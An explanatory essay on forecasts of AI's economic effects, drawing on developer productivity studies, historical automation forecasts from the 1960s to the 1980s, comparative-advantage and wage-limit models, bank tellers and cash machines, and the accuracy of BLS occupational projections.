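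*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are changes a programmer proposes to a shared program. The average developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company roughly reached its target, but only in the tenth month.

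AI probably caused only part of the increase. After removing changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised output to 1.46 times its previous level. Two stricter methods give smaller and less certain estimates. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the remaining gain came with continued use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, though people who were about to become more productive may have chosen to use AI more.

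The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that programmers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that they later reversed stayed flat. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many changes, and the company coped by automating reviews. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

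AI's effect also depended on the age of the code, much as the effect of electric motors had depended on the age of the factory. AI raised output by 44% in codebases created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which could be due to chance. The newer code also uses more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference. The company put no limit on its staff's use of AI, so its results are better evidence of what gains are possible than of what is typical.

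Writing more code has little value if the code never reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted AI with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of all the AI tools about five to seven months after adoption.

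| Measure of work | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still do between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at each stage, so more code is a poor substitute for more reviewing. At that elasticity, if writing code made up a fifth of the cost of a release, free code would raise releases by only about 35%.

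Use of new apps grew even less than the number released. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used them in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, which could account for much of the benefit.

The two studies disagree about why the gains grow over time, which matters for forecasting when they will arrive. He and colleagues found that gains grew as developers used AI more, with no clear extra gain for AI users when a better model came out. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent, soon after its release. The effect was stable for months, then rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model, Claude Opus 4.5. Firms that adopt late can catch up quickly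 if better models matter most, but will also gain late if practice matters most. The finding by Demirer and colleagues seems a little more reliable, because by the time of the later releases He and colleagues had very few developers without AI left for comparison.

### Whether AI is spreading faster than computers did

Demirer and colleagues call fast diffusion a distinguishing feature of AI, citing survey research by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. By late 2024, Americans had taken up generative AI faster overall than they had personal computers, but only about as fast at work, measured from the launch of each technology's first mass-market product.

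Measures of how heavily people use each technology are harder to compare. An article in The New York Review of Books reported that a quarter of American workers used a computer in mid-1987 and that about half did by the time the article appeared in the 1990s. Computers' share of the services of business equipment rose from 0.56% in 1979 to 4.9% in 1985. AI's share of work tasks took about three years to rise from almost nothing to the 5.7% that Todd reported. AI's share seems to have grown faster, though it is a share of tasks rather than equipment services.

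At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labelled as AI's work rose from near zero to about 90% in little more than a year. Electric motors, by contrast, took over 30 years to go from less than 0.5% of factory power to half. Firms can adopt AI quickly because they can rent it by the month and use it on computers and networks they already own.

This makes forecast dates based on past technologies unreliable. Adding electricity's 40-year lag to ChatGPT's release in November 2022 puts the surge in productivity in about 2062. Adding the 14 years between IBM's first personal computer in 1981 and the productivity rise of 1995 gives 2036. Both lags include years that firms spent buying machines or waiting for old ones to wear out, and much of that wait no longer applies to AI.

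AI can also do some of the complementary work itself, whereas electric motors could not redesign factories. The software company, for example, automated most of its code review within months of running short of reviewers. AI that speeds up AI research could shorten the delays further.

Fast adoption doesn't mean output rises equally fast, as the small increase in software releases shows. Suppose an earlier technology took 25 years to spread and firms needed another 15 to reorganise around it. If AI spreads in five years and reorganising takes as long as before, the gains arrive after 20 years instead of 40. If AI also cuts the reorganising to five years, they arrive after ten. Forecasters have good evidence for assuming faster adoption, but their limited evidence for faster reorganisation comes mostly from software, where firms can change how they work without new buildings and often without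 anyone's permission.

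## Forecasts of total employment and average wages

When machines take over part of a job, the people who did it may find other work, accept lower pay or stay unemployed. Economists have mostly expected them to find other work. Autor and Salomons write in *Robocalypse Now* that productivity growth does not threaten employment according to standard theory, but might according to much recent theory. In the newer models, machines can take over more and more of the tasks that people do.

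### Why people still have jobs

*Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor, 2015) reports that the share of American workers in agriculture fell from 41% in 1900 to 2% in 2000. Nearly all the people who left farming, or their children, found other work. Cheaper food left households with money for cars, schooling and medical care, and employers hired people to provide them.

New jobs can take a long time to replace those lost to technology. Eurofound (2019), an EU agency that studies work, modelled several scenarios in which new technology cuts costs and people spend the savings on other goods and services. In these scenarios, more jobs had still been lost than created by 2030. Income had shifted from wages to profits, which weakened consumer spending.

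New spending creates jobs for people only if employers prefer people to machines for some of the work. Comparative advantage explains why they might do so. Suppose an economy needs only two things, pages of bookkeeping and nursing visits.

| | Pages per hour | Visits per hour | Pages given up for each visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Machine | 100 | 2 | 50 |

If employers have 100 hours of labour and 10 hours of machine time, they can assign workers to bookkeeping and machines to nursing visits, and get 1,000 pages and 20 visits. If they swap the two, they get the same 1,000 pages and 100 visits. Employers therefore gain by hiring every worker as a nurse, even though a machine makes visits twice as fast as a worker.

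Workers can gain too. Before the machines, a visit traded for 10 pages of bookkeeping, because a nurse could have written 10 pages in the hour a visit takes. Once machines do all the bookkeeping, a visit trades for somewhere between 10 and 50 pages, depending on how many visits people want. At 30 pages, an hour's wage still buys one visit but three times as much bookkeeping as before. Above 50 pages, machine owners would earn more from visits than from bookkeeping and start competing with the nurses.

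A bookkeeper can't become a nurse quickly. If many bookkeepers apply for nursing jobs at once, pay for nursing visits may have to fall before employers will hire them all, and if contracts or laws prevent that, some will stay unemployed. The standard argument therefore applies to the long run, after people have retrained and wages have adjusted.

### When wages rise as well

Full employment doesn't guarantee good pay. To see when better machines raise wages, suppose an economy makes only bread, and call the price of a loaf $1. Each loaf takes $0.60 of labour (0.03 hours at $20 an hour) and $0.40 of capital. A new oven cuts the labour to 0.02 hours but raises the capital to $0.50, so a loaf costs $0.90 to make at the old wage.

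Bakers now make a profit on every loaf, so they compete for workers until the profit is gone. If the return on capital stays the same, the wage must satisfy

$0.50 + 0.02 × wage = $1,

which gives $25 an hour. Pay rises by 25%, although labour's share of the price falls from 60% to 50%. A falling labour share is therefore compatible with rising wages.

This result depends on competition, since a monopolist could keep the $0.10, and on enough saving to pay for the new ovens. If capital is scarce, its owners can demand a higher return, and wages may fall. Most importantly, the result depends on bakers still being needed to make bread.

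The economist David Ricardo at first thought machinery would benefit every class, but in 1821 he wrote that replacing labour with machines was often "very injurious" to workers. According to *Industrial Innovation Destroying Jobs*, Ricardo came to think machinery would reduce labour's share of income, and the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say replied that machines make labour more productive. Both can be right in the bread example, because labour's share falls while the wage rises.

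The evidence on employment so far supports Say. Autor and Salomons studied 19 countries over more than 35 years and found that an industry usually loses jobs when its productivity rises, but total employment usually grows when a country's productivity rises. Their data come from a period when a great deal of work still required people.

### The Triple Revolution

American unemployment was about 3% at the end of the Korean War in 1953, then rose gradually. Commentary's *Automation and the State* cited an official estimate that technology had eliminated more than a million manufacturing jobs between 1953 and 1959. Optimists replied that employment outside farming had grown by 4.3 million between 1957 and 1963. But government jobs accounted for 46% of that growth, government purchases for 19%, non-profit institutions for 16% and part-time private jobs for 14%, which left at most about 5% for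 full-time jobs created by private demand.

In March 1964 a group of activists, professors and technologists sent President Lyndon Johnson an open memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". According to Akarinohon's *The Triple Revolution*, the three revolutions were in automation, nuclear weapons and human rights. Modern Age's *To get the whole world out of bed*, a critical account, says the 32 signers expected automation to bring both abundance and rising permanent unemployment. They wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income.

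Monthly Review's *Beyond Automation* (1964), a socialist response that largely agreed with the memorandum, explained the reasoning. People need jobs to earn money to buy goods, but productivity rises by eliminating jobs, so an automated economy would run out of customers. This reasoning leaves out the possibility that cheaper goods let people buy more of something else, which is how the standard argument avoids the problem.

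Unemployment fell from 5.0% in August 1964 to 3.8% by February 1966 (Conversable Economist, 2014), so the memorandum's forecast was wrong for its own time. Its signers had also misjudged the condition the forecast depended on, since the machines of 1964 could do only a small part of the country's work.

### The automation commission

Congress responded to the same fears by creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, whose 14 members came from business, unions, universities and public life. One of them was Robert Solow, who later remarked that computers did not show up in the productivity statistics. The commission published its conclusions in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966).

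The commission's argument rests on simple arithmetic. If workers produce 3% more per hour and customers buy only 2% more, employers need fewer hours of work. Unemployment therefore falls only when

growth in output > growth in productivity + growth in the labour force − fall in hours per worker.

The commission expected that over the coming decade productivity would grow by about 2.8% a year and the labour force by about 1.9%, while working hours would fall slightly. Output would have to grow by more than 4% a year to keep unemployment from rising. The American economy had seldom grown faster than 3.5% a year for long.

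From 1953 to 1960 output had grown by only 2.4% a year. The commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have stopped unemployment from rising. It blamed weak demand and had good evidence, because unemployment fell after the government cut taxes in 1964. The least educated workers gained the most. In 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6% to 5.9% among people with eight years of schooling or less, but only from 1.5% to 1.4% among college graduates. If machines had made unskilled workers unemployable, extra spending should have done little for them.

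The commission also had reason to expect no sudden technological change within ten years. Studies suggested a major discovery took about 14 years to reach the market and perhaps another five to have a large economic effect. Almost any invention that would matter by 1975 should therefore have been visible already.

The commission concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work" and published a projection that 88.7 million people would be employed in 1975, assuming 3% unemployment. About 86 million Americans had jobs that year, not counting workers aged 14 and 15, whom the projection included. The projection was less than 3 million too high. It was slightly more accurate than a baseline that continued the early 1960s trend of 1.1 million new jobs a year, which would have been more than 3 million too low.

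The unemployment assumption was much less accurate. Unemployment fell to 3.5% in 1969 but averaged 8.5% in 1975, during a recession. The commission had said that any future rise would be the fault of public policy, which makes its claim about technology hard to refute. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books noticed this at the time, arguing that economists who define unemployment as a failure to spend enough will always prescribe more spending. The reviewer also complained that governments had no reliable way to raise spending without raising prices, a problem that became severe in the 1970s.

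The commission rejected the Triple Revolution's forecast but recommended some of the same protections. It wanted a minimum income for families and public jobs for people private employers would not hire.

### Herbert Simon's full employment forecast

Herbert Simon, who had worked on the Cowles study of atomic power, expected far more from machines than the commission did. In essays of 1960 and 1965 on the automated corporation, he forecast that by about 1985 machines would be technically able to do any work a person could do. He still expected full employment, arguing that the prices of labour and capital would adjust until employers wanted all of both. He also expected incomes to rise greatly, to an average of $28,000 per family in 1966 dollars soon after 2000, according to *Automation Anxiety*.

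Simon used comparative advantage to predict what work people would do. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes him as saying that people kept their greatest advantage in flexible thinking, flexible use of the senses and hands, and walking over rough ground. Langlois thinks the predictions in Simon's essay "hold up remarkably well".

The employment forecast roughly came true. Machines had not made workers redundant, and the number of Americans with jobs grew from about 66 million in 1960 to 107 million in 1985. However, unemployment in 1985 was 7.2%, which few economists would call full employment.

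But the machines Simon predicted did not arrive. In 1957 he and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reported that Simon still stood by the prediction. A computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997 (Conversable Economist). Simon told Staples (1983), in *Computer Intelligence*, that recognising that a room had people in it, or counting them, was still at or beyond the limit of what robots could do. He had learned that it was easier to automate a college professor than a bulldozer operator.

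Simon's forecast of employment was therefore neither right nor wrong. Most people had jobs in 1985, but machines could not yet do most human work, and almost any theory would have predicted high employment under that condition. That outcome is no evidence that wages and prices would keep everyone employed if machines could do everything.

### Leontief's warning and Leontief's model

Wassily Leontief won the Nobel prize in economics for input-output analysis, which uses a table of what each industry buys from the others. In September 1982, when American unemployment had just passed 10%, he argued in *Scientific American* that computers were taking over mental work as earlier machines had taken over physical work. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) also quotes him calling it "a simple fact that fewer people will be needed". Unemployment later fell to 5.5% or less several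 times, and averaged 4.0% in 2000.

Leontief's own model produced a less alarming forecast. In *The future impact of automation on workers* (1986), he and the economist Faye Duchin projected the American economy to 2000 and expected no dramatic unemployment by then if the transition went smoothly.

Their method first finds how much each industry must produce. If *x* is the list of outputs, *A* the table of inputs that each industry needs per unit of output, and *d* what households, governments and investors buy, then

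*x* = *A x* + *d*.

Total employment is the sum of each industry's output multiplied by the number of workers it needs per unit of output. In this calculation, automation lowers the number of workers needed per unit and adds purchases of computers and robots.

Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, describe the four scenarios.

| Scenario | What it assumes | Jobs compared with available workers |
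|---|---|---|
| 1 | No new automation or other technical change after 1980 | Far too many jobs |
| 2 | Computers and robots spread | Too many jobs |
| 3 | Computers and robots spread faster | Still too many jobs, but by less |
| 4 | The technology of scenario 3, with demand cut to fit the workforce | Just enough jobs |

In the fourth scenario, Leontief and Duchin adjusted demand until every worker had a job. Total employment therefore equaled the assumed size of the workforce and could not show whether automation would cause unemployment.

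They made two large errors, which had opposite effects on their employment forecasts. They took demand from a government forecast and didn't let it respond to lower costs, which made automation look more harmful to jobs than it was. They also assumed that nothing except computing would raise productivity, which added jobs to the forecasts that employers wouldn't have needed. The second error is clearest in farming. Since they thought computers would do little for farm work, their fourth scenario has 46% more farmers and farm workers in 1995 than in 1982, whereas actual farm employment barely changed.

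If Leontief and Duchin had corrected only the second error, the surplus jobs would have disappeared and the labour saved by computers would have appeared as unemployment. In a real economy, much of that saving leads to lower prices, higher incomes and new purchases.

Leontief and Duchin assumed that word processors would cut typing time by 80% and that 70% of typists would have one by 1990. They also assumed that managers would soon stop asking for extra work. Hunt and Hunt objected that firms buy word processors partly to produce more drafts, form letters and updated reports. A typist who works five times as fast may have almost as much to do as before.

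The elaborate model was no more accurate than a simpler one from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Its fourth scenario has total employment growing by 34% from 1982 to 1995. The Bureau projected 28% for wage and salary jobs, and actual employment grew by about a quarter.

### When machines can do everything a worker can

The New York Review of Books' review of the commission's work contains a better argument than the model does. In 1910 the United States had about 20 million horses. Each ate more oats than its predecessors, and farm animals worked fewer hours a year, so a commission on the future of horses might have predicted steady work and rising living standards for them. Then cars, trucks and tractors replaced them. Output per horse rose sharply as their numbers fell, and no amount of government spending could have saved their jobs. Leontief used the same comparison in 1983.

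Horses probably still had a comparative advantage in something, but this didn't help them because their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them.

The same can happen to a wage. Let *m* be the price of an hour of machine time, and let *a* be the number of hours of human work that the machine does in that hour. No employer who cares only about cost will pay a person more than

wage ≤ *m* ÷ *a*.

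In the bookkeeping example, *a* is 10 for pages and 2 for visits. If machine time costs $40 an hour, a bookkeeper can earn at most $4 an hour and a nurse at most $20. If machine time falls to $4 an hour, a nurse can earn at most $2 an hour, even though people still have a comparative advantage in nursing.

The limit on wages is highest in the task machines are weakest at. If machines can't do a task at all, *a* is zero and there is no limit, so workers who move to that task can still earn a good wage if buyers want enough of it. Once machines can do every task, workers have no such task to move to. Cheap copying then pushes *m* towards the cost of hardware and electricity, as in Hanson's forecast for emulated workers.

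In this case, the theory predicts low wages, and it predicts unemployment only if something keeps pay from falling. For example, if the legal minimum were $7.25 an hour, employers would use machines instead of nurses whose market wage would be $2. People might also refuse a job that pays less than the bus fare to reach it.

In the bread example, wages are no longer guaranteed to rise, because bakers are not essential anymore. Competition still passes on the savings, but they go to buyers and to the owners of whatever remains scarce.

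How much a worker can buy with the lower wage depends on which prices fall with it. Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour and spends half on goods whose only cost is machine work and half on rent. If the price of machine work falls by 90% and the wage falls by the same proportion, the worker earns $2 an hour. The goods now cost $1, but rent is still $10, so an hour's wage covers less than a fifth of the $11 needed for the same purchases.

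In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model an economy in which machines take over increasingly complex tasks as technology improves. If the complexity of human tasks has no upper limit and enough tasks are very complex, people always have work and wages can rise forever. If there is a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse.

Wages can also fall before that, because displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks. Korinek and Suh argue that wages don't fall if investment keeps pace with automation, because new factories and equipment make workers in those tasks more valuable. A forecaster who knows only that AI can do 80% of tasks therefore can't tell whether average pay will be higher or lower than today.

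### Scarce computing

Machine time may stay expensive even if it is cheap to produce. Suppose an hour costs $4 to supply, drug companies will pay $1,000 for it, and a machine does the work of two nurses. Nobody will sell that hour to a nursing agency for less than $1,000, so nurses can earn up to $500 an hour. Comparative advantage protects workers well as long as machines have more valuable things to do.

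As Hanson argued, that protection fades once machines are plentiful. After companies have met all the demand at $1,000, they have to sell to customers who will pay only $100, then $10, and the limit on nurses' pay falls too. How long this takes depends on how quickly companies can build chips and power stations. That depends partly on costs and permissions, which forecasters of nuclear power got wrong.

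Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, models an economy in which computing power keeps growing and can do all economically valuable work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it could do without. In his model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. Wages approach the value of the computing power needed to replace a worker, and labour's share of national income approaches zero.

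Even if labour's share of income is close to zero, wages may not be, because total income may be enormous. Restrepo's result is therefore stronger evidence about inequality than about poverty. The New York Review article compares workers to draught horses, which would have prospered after losing their jobs if they had owned stocks and bonds.

### People who prefer people

Some customers want a human teacher, priest or musician even if a machine performs as well. A machine can't meet that demand, so the wage limit doesn't apply to such work.

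The effect on average pay depends on how much people spend on human services. Suppose output is $100,000 per worker today and workers receive 60% of it, or $60,000 each. If machines raise output to $1 million per worker and people spend 6% of it on human services, average pay is still $60,000. If they spend 1%, average pay falls to $10,000. Rich societies could easily spend 6%, but nobody has good evidence on what people would choose when a machine is far cheaper and just as good. Horse racing employed more horses than ever after the car arrived, but far too few to replace the lost work on farms and roads.

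Langlois gave another reason to expect human work to last. He thought firms would find it cheaper to build narrow machines for well-defined tasks and leave judgement and moving about to people, whatever AI could do in principle. This was a sensible forecast in 2002, but AI companies have since found it profitable to sell general models that write software, draft contracts and translate. His argument now looks stronger for physical work than for office work.

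### Land and energy

In principle, people could ignore the machines and keep trading with each other as before. This works in the bookkeeping example because workers need only their own time. A nurse can always make one visit an hour and exchange it for another worker's 10 pages, so machines can't make workers worse off.

Real workers also need land, energy and materials, and machine owners may outbid them. Suppose a machine that does one person's work costs $0.90 an hour for hardware and $0.10 an hour for the one kilowatt-hour of electricity it uses. If data centres drive the price of electricity up to $1 a kilowatt-hour, the machine's hourly cost rises from $1 to $1.90. The limit on the person's wage rises by 90%, but the cost of heating a home with electricity rises tenfold.

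Expensive energy protects workers only if they need less of it than the machines that compete with them. Governments could also reserve land or energy for people, or tax the owners and share out the money, so a forecast that wages will fall below the cost of living depends on politics as well as technology.

### How far the condition is met

The Remote Labor Index is one of the more direct measures of whether AI can do paid work. It is the share of real freelance projects that AI agents complete at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both its earlier Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

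That is very fast progress, but AI still fails on more than half of these projects, and the index covers only work that people can do remotely on a computer. Machines still cannot do all paid work, which also includes cooking, nursing and repairing roofs, so the condition for a general collapse in wages is not met.

The labour market looks much as one would expect from the standard argument. HRD America reports that US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although payrolls fell by 6,000 and hiring stalled. Fortune reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the well over a million people US employers normally lay off or dismiss each month. Goldman also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend.

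The layoff count could be too high or too low. Some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, while others may use AI to avoid hiring, which would not appear in the count. This missed hiring matters most for young people looking for a first job in an occupation exposed to AI. Data-centre construction may end once companies have built what they need.

Low unemployment in 2026 is no better a test of full substitution than it would have been in 1985, the year in Simon's forecast. It may also give little warning that full substitution is near. Average pay can hold up as AI takes over more tasks, as long as workers can move to well-paid tasks that machines can't do. If machines then become able to do those remaining tasks within a few years, wages could fall quickly, even after decades in which the standard forecast had been right.

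## Forecasts of which occupations grow or shrink

A technology can halve employment in one occupation and double it in another while total employment stays the same. Economists usually forecast such shifts with the task model, which Acemoglu applied to the whole economy.

### From tasks to jobs

The forecaster starts with a list of an occupation's tasks, often from O*NET, a US government database of what people do at work, and judges which of them a machine could do. The forecaster then compares the machine's cost with the worker's, because a firm gains nothing by automating a task that people do more cheaply. Adding up the hours left to people gives the labour needed for each unit of output. Finally, the forecaster estimates how many more units customers will buy if the price falls.

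A hypothetical law firm handles tenancy disputes. Each case takes a paralegal ten hours at $30 an hour, and the firm has no other costs.

| Task | Hours per case | Can software do it? | Software's cost per hour of work replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | 4 | Yes | $5 |
| Drafting letters | 2 | Yes, but a lawyer must correct them | $40 |
| Interviewing tenants | 4 | No | – |

Software could do 60% of the work, but the firm uses it only for reading documents, which makes up 40% of it. A case now takes six hours of a paralegal's time and costs $200 instead of $300. With the same number of cases, the firm would need 40% fewer paralegals.

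If competition forces the firm to pass on the saving, more tenants will hire it. How many more depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage rise in purchases for each 1% fall in price. If ε is the same at every price, the number of cases rises to 1.5^ε times its old level, and

paralegal jobs = 0.6 × 1.5^ε × their old number.

| ε | Change in cases | Change in paralegal jobs |
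|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +22% | −27% |
| 1 | +50% | −10% |
| 1.26 | +67% | None |
| 2 | +125% | +35% |

The same software, with the same saving, can therefore eliminate a quarter of the jobs or add a third.

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives a simpler rule for machines that make workers more productive at no added cost. The price falls in proportion to the labour saved, so each 1% rise in output per worker changes employment by about (ε − 1)%. Employment grows if ε is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. The law firm's break-even point is higher because the firm spends part of the saving on software.

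Bessen, who studies technology at Boston University's law school, argues that ε falls as a product gets cheaper. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but people bought a hundred times as much cloth, which implies that employment more than tripled. Most people had owned few clothes when cloth was expensive. Once they had enough, further price cuts increased sales only slightly, and productivity growth began to reduce employment. Mills weaving broad cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, although imports caused some of that loss.

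Bessen's model reproduces the rise and fall of jobs in textiles, steel and cars reasonably well, but he built it knowing how employment in those industries had changed. A forecaster using it in 1900 would have had to guess when Americans would have as much cloth as they wanted.

### Bank tellers and cash machines

American banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s. The machines took over two of a teller's most common tasks, paying out cash and accepting deposits. *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) reports that the number of tellers needed to run an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to win customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%.

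Multiplying the change in tellers per branch by the change in the number of branches (13/20 × 1.43 = 0.93) gives a loss of about 7% of urban teller jobs. A forecaster who knew exactly how the machines would change staffing within a branch, but ignored new branches, would have predicted a 35% loss. Nationally, teller employment stayed broadly stable from 1980 to 2010, according to Fortune (2026). The tellers who remained spent less time counting cash and more time selling the bank's services.

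Cash machines were probably not the only reason for the new branches. In the same period, states and then Congress removed limits on where banks could open branches, so some of the growth might have happened anyway.

Then customers began to bank on their phones. The number of American bank branches peaked at over 90,000 around 2010 and then fell by roughly 20,000, according to Richmond Fed figures. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that teller employment has fallen by nearly 30% since 2010. In *Tellers*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects it to fall another 13% between 2025 and 2035, from 339,200 jobs.

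Cash machines and phones had opposite effects on demand for the tasks that machines couldn't do. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, which created more work for tellers at the counter, while phones gave customers less reason to go there. Someone who studied cash machines and concluded that automation doesn't threaten tellers' jobs would have been right for decades, but badly wrong once customers began banking on their phones.

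### Official job projections

BLS has published projections of employment by occupation for over 70 years, and it regularly checks them. It first projects employment in each industry, then estimates how each industry's mix of occupations will change. If hospital employment grows by 10% and nurses' share of it stays the same, hospital nursing jobs also grow by 10%.

Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, found that BLS had projected broad occupational trends fairly accurately but had not become more accurate over time. Veneri (1997) found that the employment projections for 1995 were right about the direction of change for all nine major occupational groups but were too low for six of them.

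The latest review, BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, compares the projections for 2014 to 2024 with what happened. BLS got the direction right for 86% of occupational groups, compared with 82% of occupations in the evaluation for 2004 to 2014. The 86% is only slightly better than the result of predicting growth for every group, which would have been right 82% of the time because only four of the 22 major groups shrank between 2014 and 2024.

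BLS also uses a harder baseline, in which each occupation keeps its share of total employment. The errors below are in percentage points of total employment, added up across occupations.

| 2014–24 | BLS | Constant shares |
|---|---|---|
| Total error, 22 major groups | 9.6 | 11.5 |
| Total error, detailed occupations | 19.6 | 21.1 |
| Detailed occupations where it was closer | 475 | 345 |

BLS has specialists who study each industry's technology, but its forecasts were only slightly better than assuming that nothing would change. On the measure of skill used earlier, where 0 means no better than that baseline and 1 means perfect, they score 0.17 for the major groups and 0.07 for detailed occupations.

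BLS did much better than the baseline for factory workers, office staff, and doctors, nurses and other health practitioners. Automation had been reducing factory and office workers' share of jobs for decades, and an ageing population was certain to need more health practitioners. BLS did worse than the baseline for healthcare support workers and slightly worse for managers, the group with the largest error.

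The agency also expected occupations to grow by an average of 6.5%, but they grew by 12.9%. It attributes the difference to the recoveries from the 2008 recession and the pandemic. Comparing shares of employment removes most of this error. That is a fair way to test forecasts of which occupations grow faster than others, but the projections would still have misled a student who wanted to know how many jobs there would be. BLS's *Methods of Projections Evaluation* says the agency didn't review its projections for 2020 because of the pandemic, and they would probably have done badly.

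### Routine work and middle-wage jobs

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers replace people in routine tasks, which follow rules a programmer can write down. Computers should therefore take over record-keeping and repetitive assembly, but make people who solve problems or manage others more productive. Economists later used this idea to explain why jobs were disappearing from the middle of the wage range. Clerks and machine operators earned middling wages for routine work, while cleaners and carers earned less for work that needs sight, dexterity and common sense.

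The theory's forecast has done well for broad occupational groups. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' baseline holds each group's share of employment constant, so its error is the change in that share. Between 2014 and 2024, office support's share of American employment fell by about 2.1 percentage points and factory production's fell by 0.8.

The theory that computers replace routine work is less reliable for single occupations. Bank tellers are one of its examples of routine work, but teller numbers were stable for years because demand for branches grew. Customer service representatives often work from a script, yet their numbers grew by 32% between 2008 and 2018.

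The judgement about what machines could not do was right for a while but is now out of date. The paper's list of non-routine tasks included legal writing and truck driving, which nobody could then reduce to written rules. Newer AI learns from examples instead, and by 2026 it routinely drafts legal documents. The economic reasoning, that firms stop paying people for work a machine does more cheaply, has held up better than the list of tasks.

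### The 47% estimate

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford tried to predict what machines would be able to do next. For *The Future of Employment* (2013), they and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. They then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702 occupations, and concluded that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two.

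Frey and Osborne estimated only which jobs computers could do, and said they did not try to estimate how many employers would automate. In the law firm example, they stopped at the second column from the right, before comparing costs or asking how many more tenants would hire a cheaper firm. Many readers still took their estimate to mean that nearly half of all jobs would disappear.

In a follow-up for BLS, Michael Handel tested the popular reading that 47% of jobs would be lost. An occupation that shrinks by 25% a decade loses 44% of its jobs over 20 years, which is close to 47%. Between 1999 and 2018, only 15% of occupations shrank that fast, and they held 9% of jobs in 1999.

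Handel also followed 27 occupations that well-known books and papers on automation had used as examples of jobs at risk. The table compares BLS's projections for some of them with the actual outcomes.

| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | +22.2% | +49.4% |
| Customer service representatives | +17.7% | +32.0% |
| Heavy truck drivers | +12.9% | +8.9% |
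| Reservation and ticket agents | +8.1% | −20.5% |
| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| All 27 | +7.8% | +7.5% |

Together the 27 occupations grew slightly faster than total American employment, which rose by 6.6%. BLS was almost exactly right about the total only because large errors cancelled out. It badly underestimated the steepest declines, which supports Frey and Osborne's complaint that its projections lag behind technology. But employment of telemarketers and programmers had already fallen by more than 30% between 1999 and 2009, so newer AI can't have started the decline. Some programmers also moved into jobs that the statistics count as software development.

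Part of the gap between the fears and the outcome came from overestimating what machines could do. Some writers counted three million truck drivers as vulnerable to self-driving trucks, although only 1.7 million drove heavy trucks, and not all of those worked on the long motorway routes that suit automation. The rest came from ignoring demand. Growth in online shopping, for example, can create warehouse jobs even as warehouses need fewer people per parcel.

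Handel's check ends in 2018, before much of the AI that Frey and Osborne expected had arrived, so it provides little evidence about whether they judged the technology correctly. But their ranking now looks doubtful, because they rated low-paid work as the most vulnerable and thought jobs that need creativity or social skill were fairly safe, whereas the AI of 2026 is best at well-paid work done on a computer.

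### Jobs that could move abroad

Offshoring, which moves work to another country, raises the same forecasting problem, with foreign workers in place of machines. Blinder (2007), in *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, ranked 817 occupations by how easily workers could deliver the service from a long distance without much loss of quality. A radiographer has to be in the room with the patient, but someone who types up medical notes doesn't. Blinder estimated that 22 to 29% of American jobs were or would become offshorable within a decade or two. Like Frey and Osborne, he did not estimate how many would actually move abroad.

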